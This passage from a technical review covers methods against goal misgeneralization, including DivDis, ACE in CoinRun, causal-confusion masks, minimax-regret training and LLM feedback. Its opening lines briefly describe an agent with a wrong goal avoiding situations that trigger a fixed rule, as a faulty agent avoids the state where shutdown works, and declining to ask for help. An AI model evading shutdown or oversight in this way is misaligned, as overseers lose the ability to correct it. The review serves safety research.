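A fixed rule outside the agent's control has the advantage that it doesn't rely on the agent's report. But an agent that has settled on a wrong goal could still try to avoid the situations that trigger the rule, much as Carey's faulty agent avoids the state in which its shutdown command works.

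Plaut also allows the training process to continue after deployment. A mentor could then correct mistakes that the original training missed, but these corrections depend on the agent asking for help, and an agent that has already settled on a wrong goal has a reason not to ask.

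## Producing rival goals and asking which is right

An agent can ask which of two goals is right only if it has both, and ordinary training usually produces one. Training several networks separately doesn't reliably help, since they often learn the same simple solution. Some methods therefore deliberately train a system to learn more than one explanation of the same data. They then look for situations where the explanations conflict and use a small amount of extra information to choose between them.

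### Two heads that fit the same labels

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method of this kind for classifiers, called DivDis. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads, on top of shared features. Every head must label the training photographs correctly. The designers also supply unlabelled photographs from the new setting, and training pushes the heads to classify these independently of each other.

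With the heads numbered $i=1,2,\dots$, training minimises

$$\sum_i E_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I_{ij}+\lambda_2\sum_i B_i$$

Here $E_i$ is head $i$'s usual classification error on the labelled photographs. The penalty $B_i$ stops a head from giving nearly every new photograph the same label, by keeping its share of "cow" answers close to an expected share. The middle term uses $I_{ij}$, the mutual information between the answers of heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled photographs:

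$$I_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

Here $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of photographs for which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, while $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. The mutual information is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The last two terms are weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

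Suppose there are two heads, and the new photographs are of four kinds in equal numbers:

| New photograph | Head 1 (goes by the animal) | Head 2 (goes by the background) |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |

Each pair of answers occurs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is 0. If head 2 also classified by the animal, the two answers would always match and the mutual information would be 1 bit. Training penalises mutual information, so it favours a second head that uses the background. The mutual information would also be 1 bit if head 2 contradicted head 1 on every new photograph. Lee and colleagues wanted to penalise this too, because a head can contradict another without using any new feature.

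DivDis then finds the photographs on which the heads disagree most, requests labels for a few of them, and keeps the head that classifies the most correctly. Here, one label for a cow on sand is enough to choose between the heads, while a label for a cow on grass wouldn't help because both heads classify it as a cow.

Labelling photographs at random is simpler but less efficient. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), which studies networks combined with logical rules, reports, based on experiments, that the number of random labels needed is roughly proportional to the number of possible inputs divided by the number on which the rival solutions disagree. If the heads disagree on only one photograph in 100, random labelling takes about 100 times as many labels as it would if they disagreed on all of them.

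The number of labels also depends on how different the heads are. Lee and colleagues show that, with $N$ heads and a gap of $\Delta$ between the error rates of the best two,

$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to pick the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two heads and 95% confidence, that is 55 labels if the error rates are 40 percentage points apart and 877 if they are 10 points apart.

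### How much the second head is worth

Lee and colleagues changed a standard set of bird photographs so that in training every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary classifier scored 7.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and an ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. DivDis with two heads and 16 labels scored 82.4%.

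Labels helped very little unless training had first produced two different solutions to choose between. When Lee and colleagues used labels to pick the better of two independently trained networks, the score was 36.0%, barely above the ensemble's. With two different solutions, very few labels were needed. On tasks like this one, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two other methods that used 128 to adjust a trained classifier.

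In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, and the intended task was to recognise the vehicle. On new combinations, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis got more than 75% right. A single well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head.

A person could even choose between the heads without a label from the new setting. Lee and colleagues used a visualisation technique to highlight the part of an image each head relied on. On an ordinary training image, both heads gave the same answer, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A mentor who sees what each answer is based on can therefore tell two goals apart even in a familiar situation.

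The gains were smaller on a naturally occurring problem. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain inserted to treat it, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues had also picked the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which is possible only after noticing that drains might be a problem.

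### What the unlabelled data must contain

Suppose the new photographs again show only cows on grass and camels on sand. All heads that fit the training labels will then give the same answers. The mutual information will be 1 bit whichever features the heads use, so training does nothing to make them use different ones. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis's performance falls towards chance as the unlabelled data approach this extreme.

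The opposite extreme is also bad for DivDis. If all the new photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, an animal head and a background head disagree on every one, and the penalty is again 1 bit. The loss is then lower for a second head that disagrees with the first on only half of the photographs. A related method called D-BAT, which rewards disagreement on every image, works best at this extreme and worse on an even mix. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data didn't suit the method. Designers would therefore need some idea of how often the two explanations conflict in the new setting before they know what the explanations are.

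Even with a good mix, the heads can disagree about something irrelevant. There are over a million ways to label 20 new photographs "cow" or "camel", and a flexible enough network can produce any of them while fitting the training labels. If the cows in training also happened to be photographed in the morning, one head might learn the background and the other the light. Both would then call a cow on evening sand a camel, so asking about it would not reveal a head that recognises animals. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for a test set of 1,000 images, 1,999 heads can fit the training data and agree with each other on at most half of the test images without any of them beating guessing.

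How well DivDis works depends on which features the network tends to find, and this varies between networks. Switching from the best network design or pretraining method to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. In one experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues changed only the unlabelled images. The accuracy of one type of network fell from 89.2% to 55.4%, while another's rose from 56.7% to 77.0%. Increasing the number of heads from two to five didn't make up for a poor choice of network.

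Extra heads helped Lee and colleagues on images made of four pictures, each of which alone predicted the label in training. But the heads learned the easy pictures much more readily than the hard ones. With four heads, the best one for the hardest picture was 53.4% accurate. Guessing gives 50%, and the benchmark's estimate of achievable accuracy was 68.7%. If the coin in CoinRun is as hard to learn as that picture was, two heads could both fail to learn it.

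Listing all the rivals is safer where possible. *REALITrees* (2026) does this for decision trees, which classify an input through a short series of tests. It finds every tree that fits the labelled data nearly as well as the best one, and uses the differences between their predictions to choose what to label next. A large neural network has far too many solutions to list.

### ACE and the misplaced coin

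In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same general idea to the coin game, using a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). To their knowledge, nobody had tried training for disagreement in reinforcement learning before.

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and kept images of situations that did and didn't bring a reward.
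2. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly right and saving the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward information there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
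5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in levels with the coin elsewhere, using the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. On 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place, they compared both versions with a standard agent and a script that chose randomly among three rightward moves.

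| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging the two goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The ACE agent scored 12.57 points more than the standard agent, and half of that gain (6.28 points) came from a human's single yes-or-no answer. The human answered before the agent had to act in earnest, so the agent didn't have to recognise the right moment to ask, which the triggers that Trinh and colleagues tested had failed to do.

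The prudent agent got the other half without asking anyone, but CoinRun makes this easy because reaching the wall does no harm and doesn't end the level. If touching the coin ends the level, as in the original game, an agent can earn both rewards by going to the wall first and then returning to the coin. That isn't possible where one choice rules out the other.

Some of the final ACE agent's improvement may have come from extra practice, because it had trained in levels with misplaced coins and the standard agent had not. Giving a standard agent the same practice, but rewarding it for reaching the wall, would have shown how much. With 50,000 test levels, chance in the choice of levels accounts for only about 0.2 points, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the scores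 don't show whether it was pursuing the wrong goal or failed a jump.

The biggest gap is in the third step. Many reward functions would fit the ordinary levels, and Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of rivals can easily contain nothing useful. ACE produced the two candidates that mattered, but Armstrong and colleagues call the algorithm proprietary and don't explain how it found them. Other researchers therefore can't check whether it would work as well in a game whose rival goals nobody had already identified.

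They also had a commercial interest in the method. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the five authors, cofounded Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported in *Fortune* that the company had recently raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and had a patent pending on ACE. Kahn describes ACE as testing its hypotheses until one fits the new data, but in the experiment that scored 71.70%, a person chose the hypothesis.

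### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

Imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, has a similar ambiguity. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns from a video of someone driving. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that brakes when the light is on will match the driver almost perfectly, but it will never start braking by itself.

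A car like this isn't a case of goal misgeneralization, because it doesn't competently pursue a wrong goal, but its designers also have two explanations for the same data. The demonstrations contain a little evidence that the light isn't the reason to brake, since it is still off when the driver starts braking. If each stop lasts 50 video frames, only one of them shows this. De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of a similar cue, the previous action, by adding it to the policy's input in simple control tasks and Atari games. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did.

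Their remedy was to learn a policy for every possible set of causes. Let $X$ be a list of $n$ inputs and $G$ a mask of ones and zeros that says which of them the policy may use. One network learns all $2^n$ policies together by training with random masks:

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\,G])$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, so a zero hides that input. This guarantees that the candidates include the policy that ignores the light, even if nobody suspected the light.

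The next step is to find the right mask. De Haan and colleagues first checked whether the demonstrations alone could identify the causes in MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Given the previous state and action, the two real causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information about the expert's next action. The irrelevant input carried 0.027 bits, so it looked slightly more like a cause than either real one.

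They then tried two ways of getting more information. One is to ask the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most, measured by

$$D(X)=\mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_G(X)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X))\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the average of all the policies. This is the disagreement term from the entropy identity described earlier, with masks in place of network parameters. A pedestrian in the road with the brake light off would score highly, because policies that look at the pedestrian brake and policies that look only at the light don't. The expert's answer then counts against the light.

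The other way is to run the policies and see how much reward each earns. This requires no expert, only the total reward for each run. A system with 30 inputs has about a billion masks, too many to try, so de Haan and colleagues estimated a weight for each input from the runs they had and chose the mask with the highest predicted score.

Both methods found the true causes in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The trial-run method needed tens of episodes, while a rival imitation method needed about 1,500 on Hopper. In one MountainCar comparison, the reward was −137 after 30 trial runs and −140 after 20 expert queries. DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert about states the learner visits, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

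Expert queries didn't work in the Atari games, although trial runs did. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays. A policy could match the expert in nearly every frame of Pong and still miss the ball.

The inputs must also separate causes from irrelevant information. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each one mixed several quantities, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the Atari games, they had to train another network to turn the screen into a list of separate features. If a similar list for CoinRun left out the coin, no mask could restore it.

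### New situations, answers and outcomes

Unlabelled situations, mentor answers and trial runs each provide different information. Unlabelled levels with a misplaced coin let a system discover that "get the coin" and "reach the wall" are different goals, but they can't show which one the designers wanted. A mentor's answer can, if someone asks in a situation where the goals conflict. DivDis and ACE therefore need both unlabelled situations and mentor answers, while de Haan and colleagues' masks produce the candidate goals without new situations and need new situations only to choose between the candidates.

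Trial runs can show which goal is right without a mentor. If one policy seeks the coin and another seeks the wall, running each once in a level with a misplaced coin could be enough, as long as the agent sees the reward. The ACE agent could not have done this, because it received no reward in the new levels. The reward must also be correct in those levels, which is hard to guarantee for situations the designers didn't foresee. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also assumes a correct reward when it trains on situations that distinguish the goals, and suggests that future work could treat the true goal as underspecified in them.

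The main problem with trial runs is safety. De Haan and colleagues suggest them for cases where putting a human driver in the situations a learner might meet would be too dangerous. But their search starts by giving every mask the same chance, and half of all masks hide any given input, so the car would be unable to see pedestrians in about half of the first runs. This is acceptable in a simulator accurate enough to show the consequences, but on a real road the search would cause the harm that asking for help is supposed to prevent. ACE's exploration has a milder version of the same problem, since moving right through 50 levels means running past coins.

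Later work on robots has kept the masks. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies random masks to the image features inside a modern robot controller and still picks the best mask by the reward from trial runs. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose a mask without expert queries or rewards by varying the state in which the system starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. Erring toward keeping inputs is right if one of them could be the coin, but they tested the method only on two simple control tasks.

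### Learned rewards and language models

Many systems now learn their reward from people who compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better. These comparisons can fit more than one goal, just as training levels can. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment on three robot tasks in which the learned reward relied on the wrong features even after large numbers of comparisons. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a learned reward may favour long answers, flattery or certain keywords regardless of quality.

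The choice of comparisons therefore matters more than their number. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, note that people teaching a robot can attend to only a few things at once. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup might concentrate on keeping it upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. Earlier methods could detect such neglected features, but then asked the person to demonstrate again. Merker and colleagues instead ask the person to compare movements that differ in the neglected feature, and they explain what to look at. In simulation, when there were few questions, choosing them this way did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together.

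*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses pairs of answers that are equally good. If people's preferred answers also tended to be longer, a language model could learn to prefer length itself. A tie between a short answer and a long one is evidence against this, so it serves the same purpose as a level with a misplaced coin. The method picks the ties that should most reduce the model's reliance on misleading features, whereas most methods for choosing comparisons are designed to save labelling effort or reduce uncertainty. Choosing comparisons by uncertainty could miss the problem, because a model that has confidently learned to prefer long answers may not be uncertain about them. But somebody presumably has to suspect length before the method can measure how much the model relies on it.

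Unlabelled text can also help. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this by having models pick the odd one out from five foods. If the training lists always contain four fruits and one other food, "pick the one that isn't a fruit" works as well as the intended rule. On lists with four foods of another kind, a reward model trained only on the original preferences often did no better than guessing. The proposed method learned the intended rule when unlabelled lists of the new kind were added. Those lists don't show which item is correct, so the method must depend on a built-in bias towards features that carry over between the two kinds of list. This bias helps only when the intended goal relies on such features.

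A language model's general knowledge about people can also supply the missing information. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to predict which parts of the robot's surroundings are relevant, given a demonstration and a spoken or written instruction. Training then makes the learned reward ignore the rest. This replaces de Haan and colleagues' search over masks with the language model's common sense, which requires no risky trial runs but may be wrong about an unusual user.

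For tasks described in words, a model can generate its own rival interpretations. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) has a language model write several candidate solutions to an ambiguous task and then ask the user the question that best divides them. With eight equally likely candidates, a question that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single candidate from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. The model has to judge correctly which candidates fit each answer.

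This approach needs candidates that differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on short programming tasks with details missing from the descriptions. On average, the programs a model wrote for the same task were 2.79 times as inconsistent as with full descriptions, and a trigger could use that kind of signal. But when models wrote ten programs for each task in one widely used set, all ten behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the version of the set. A system that asks only when its candidates disagree would not ask about those tasks. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* tries to get more variety by making the model's sampling more random or telling it to list "diverse and representative" solutions. Like a second head in DivDis, an extra solution obtained this way is useful only if it differs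 on something the user cares about.

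## Training on rare situations that separate the goals

If designers can build situations in which two goals conflict, and can reward the agent correctly there, they can add those situations to ordinary training. The reward will favor the right goal, so they may not need to ask anyone which goal that is. How many of these situations the agent needs depends on how often they occur and how much reward it loses in each one by pursuing the proxy goal.

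### A few misplaced coins

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents on mixtures of levels, most with the coin at the wall and some with it in a random place. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the levels made the agents much less likely to skip a coin that wasn't at the wall, and randomising it in more levels helped further.

In another version of the maze game, the cheese appeared at random within a square region in the upper right corner, and the region's side ranged from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. If every square of a five-by-five region is equally likely, the cheese is away from the corner in 96% of mazes, so the agents relied on location even when situations that separated the two goals were common. This is probably because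 each maze penalised heading for the corner only slightly, since a mouse that goes there usually ends up near the cheese.

Shah and colleagues repeated the coin game with a different training algorithm and an agent that had memory. When the training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, even near the start, where it had never seen one. Mild variety was enough here but not in the maze. This may be because an agent that runs past a coin gets no reward unless it turns back, but the two agents differed too much to be sure.

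### Information that hardly affects the reward

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld game, the agent overvalued shields even though the training data showed that only apples earn reward. An apple earns one point, and colliding with a monster loses one. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

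That agent had trained on episodes of 25 steps, which usually end before the monsters are gone. The researchers trained other agents on episodes of 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200. The agent trained on 25-step episodes still collected some apples, and its behaviour fell between the intended goal and always preferring shields. The agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

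A policy that overvalues shields loses reward only when there are no monsters. Suppose such moments make up 2% of the steps in a short episode, and the policy collects only half the available points in them. It then loses only about 1% of the available reward, so training does little to correct it. The same policy could lose half the available reward in the later part of a long episode.

In another of their games, Tree Gridworld, the situations that distinguish the goals arise without any help from the designers, but only when the agent makes the mistake they would have wanted to prevent. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It learns continuously, and the environment is never reset. At first it chops so badly that about ten trees usually remain, and any improvement in its chopping increases its reward. Until it is good enough to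 clear the forest, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" therefore require the same improvements. In most copies of the environment, the agent cleared the forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the trees never recovered.

### Why average reward tolerates a proxy goal

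*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), analyses how rare the situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy can be before training fails. Standard reinforcement learning aims to maximise average reward over the training levels, but in practice it finds only an approximately optimal policy. If distinguishing levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy goal earns close to the maximum average reward, so training can settle on it.

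They propose minimising regret instead. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$. Its regret is the shortfall from the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels that maximizes the agent's average regret, and the agent looks for the policy that makes this maximum as low as possible.

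Suppose 1% of training levels have a misplaced coin, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise. After training, 90% of levels have a misplaced coin.

| What the agent does when the coin is misplaced | Average reward in training | Highest regret the adversary can cause | Average reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the coin half the time | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
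| Always goes to the wall | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 |

If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average reward, all three policies qualify. If it stops at any policy within 0.02 of the lowest possible regret, only the first does, because the adversary can fill the whole mixture with misplaced coins.

The general results have the same form. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\beta$ their share after training, and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, with total reward scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose that in each distinguishing level, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses more than $C$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in training, but after training pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$. Training can therefore end with such a policy,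 but the theorem doesn't show that it will, because it doesn't model inductive bias.

For minimax regret, let $\Lambda$ be any mixture of levels. Their second theorem amounts to this:

$$\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(\pi;\Lambda')\ge\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda')-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }\Lambda'$$

The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level. A single policy could then be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. That includes the mixture the agent meets after training, provided all its levels come from the space the adversary could draw on. If the agent sees only part of each level, the bound rises by the regret that even the best policy can't avoid.

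Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which the adversary looks for levels where the agent earns little reward. The adversary found impossible mazes, where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. With most training mixtures, these made up about 80% of its collection, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero for every policy in an impossible maze.

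### An adversary that collects hard levels

Real training methods can only approximate this adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on randomly generated levels with two of them.

Robust prioritized level replay repeatedly generates new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each one, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096 levels. The agent trains on levels from this buffer. If new levels come in batches of 256 and 1% of them are distinguishing, each batch contains two or three distinguishing levels on average. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on those levels, so they tend to stay in the buffer and the agent trains on them repeatedly.

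The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on. In the main experiments it could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but it couldn't move the cheese away from the corner. It could therefore make new distinguishing levels only by altering ones it had already found.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. One estimator uses the highest reward the agent has earned there. The other, an "oracle", finds the true best reward by searching the maze, which is feasible only because the mazes are small.

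The researchers built three grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also tried shares of zero and 100%.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
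| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore isn't a general rule. Even within one game, the threshold depends on how easily the network learns each goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received six copies of the grid marking the dish but only one of the grid marking the cheese. With only one copy of the dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare, and adding copies made it much more likely to fail. The regret-based methods did about equally well regardless of the number of copies.

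In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the levels generated, and some needed a smaller share. ACCEL with the oracle did well in all three games at every share above zero. With a share of 1 in 100,000, a run of 200 million steps with batches of 256 would have generated only about 16 distinguishing levels for ACCEL to copy.

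Running ordinary training for longer also exposes the agent to more distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, this helped when the share of these levels was 1 in 1,000, but had less and less effect at lower shares. Even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the failure than most regret-based methods did within 200 million. Those figures leave out the steps that regret-based methods use to evaluate levels, which roughly doubled the time for a run. But ordinary training ran for 7.5 times as many steps, so most regret-based methods still did better in much less time.

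### When the adversary misses the mistake

As distinguishing levels became rarer, the adversary found fewer of them, and every method except ACCEL with the oracle eventually failed. The researchers also tested some of the trained agents on 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Some agents that usually found the cheese still missed it when it was in certain positions.

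The most instructive failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best result. If an agent has never done well in a level because it wastes time on surplus keys, the highest reward on record there is low. The estimated regret is then low too, although the true regret is high, so the adversary misses the agent's mistake. This matters less in the cheese games, where an agent can reach the cheese by accident and so raise the estimate. In Keys and Chests, an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance in levels with few chests. Editing levels apparently made the problem worse, because ACCEL followed the misleading estimates further than the method without edits did.

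Using the CoinRun critic as a trigger for asking for help has a similar problem. In both cases, the estimate depends on the agent's own learning and is least reliable where the agent has learned the wrong thing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls the misestimation of regret a fundamental challenge and adds that an adversary can also choose levels in which the agent did badly by chance. Newer work, such as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), seeks better estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best possible reward, which would help if that policy didn't share the agent's mistake.

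### What is left for a mentor

An agent that has learned the intended goal from such levels needs to ask for help less often. In CoinRun, it would go to the misplaced coin.

Training of this kind might also help agents ask for help when they still need it. Mini and colleagues' maze network represented the cheese, probably because the cheese had moved around in training. Moving the coin in a small share of training levels might likewise lead a network to represent the coin, even if the share were too small to correct the goal. The trigger for asking could then respond to that representation. Nobody seems to have tested this.

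But an adversary can't amplify a situation that the generator never produces. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the regret-based methods failed, as ordinary training did, unless their edits could create such levels. For example, ACCEL succeeded at a share of zero when the researchers let it move the cheese to a random square. But someone had to decide to make the cheese movable, just as someone had to choose the distance measure for Plaut and colleagues' agent. Choosing what to vary requires less foresight than naming the proxy goal, because designers can randomise everything they can think of and let the adversary select the variations that matter. As Shah and colleagues point out, it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variation, and people often fail to do so even for image classifiers.

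The generator doesn't have to cover every case. In another test, the levels that distinguished the goals placed the cheese only in a limited region around the corner. The regret-based methods still increased the share of those levels, and some agents learned to find the cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did poorly whatever the size of the region.

Some goals differ only in situations where designers can't be trusted to give the right reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from correct labels given by a human engineer. The agent might learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals differ only when the engineer would be wrong, as with code written to deceive. An adversary might find such code, but the engineer's label for it would reward the wrong goal. Asking the engineer for help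 would not solve this either.

### A language model as the source of the goal

When designers have no reward for the new situations, they might get one from a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tests this in the maze game with GPT-4 Turbo.

1. An agent trained with the cheese in a limited region in the upper right corner, for two-thirds of a planned 75 million steps.
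2. GPT-4 read a description of the game and examples of the agent's routes, and suggested how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.
3. The agent ran through 158 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, without learning from them. GPT-4 compared the routes in 1,800 pairs and said which it preferred.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the game's own reward.

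They compared this agent with a standard agent that had used the game's reward throughout. With the cheese placed anywhere, the new agent earned more reward for seven of the ten region sizes and matched the standard agent for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4.

At size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, there was no gain, as expected from the likelihood argument. The reward model may have contained the information that cheese matters more than corners, but the agent used it only in mazes where going to the corner always led to the cheese. The new mazes would have been more useful as training levels, but the researchers deliberately assumed that the designers couldn't change the training environment.

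Half of the routes shown to GPT-4 reached the cheese. It correctly classified 77% of all the routes as reaching the cheese or not, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as promising for supervising systems at tasks the supervisor can't do. The evidence for that is thin, because a short program could have checked the routes without error. The prompt also stated that the goal was for the mouse to get to the cheese, so the intended goal came from the people who wrote the prompt. GPT-4 identified the ambiguity and applied the stated goal to new mazes, which is still useful because the designers didn't have to think of the ambiguity themselves.

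*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) addresses errors in feedback from a language model. It uses the model's rankings as a shaping function, an extra reward that guides the agent towards promising states. Agents learned faster and earned more reward than with common alternatives, even when many of the rankings were wrong. This kind of shaping normally leaves the best policy unchanged, so it is better suited to coping with errors than to choosing between goals.

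With language models, developers can state the preference before the ambiguous training begins. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of the behaviour. In a toy example, two models received the same fine-tuning data, which expressed preferences among cheeses. One model had already trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, each model applied the explanation from its documents more widely. In Bayesian terms, the fine-tuning data fitted both explanations equally well, so their likelihood ratio was 1, and the documents had changed the prior odds.

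It is unclear how long such a change lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Those documents weren't specifications, so the result doesn't directly contradict the cheese example.

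*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that documents and fine-tuning work well together, but that documents describing a behaviour are less effective when neither they nor the fine-tuning data give a direct example of it. If the same holds for asking for help, developers would have to show a model examples of asking as well as tell it when to ask.
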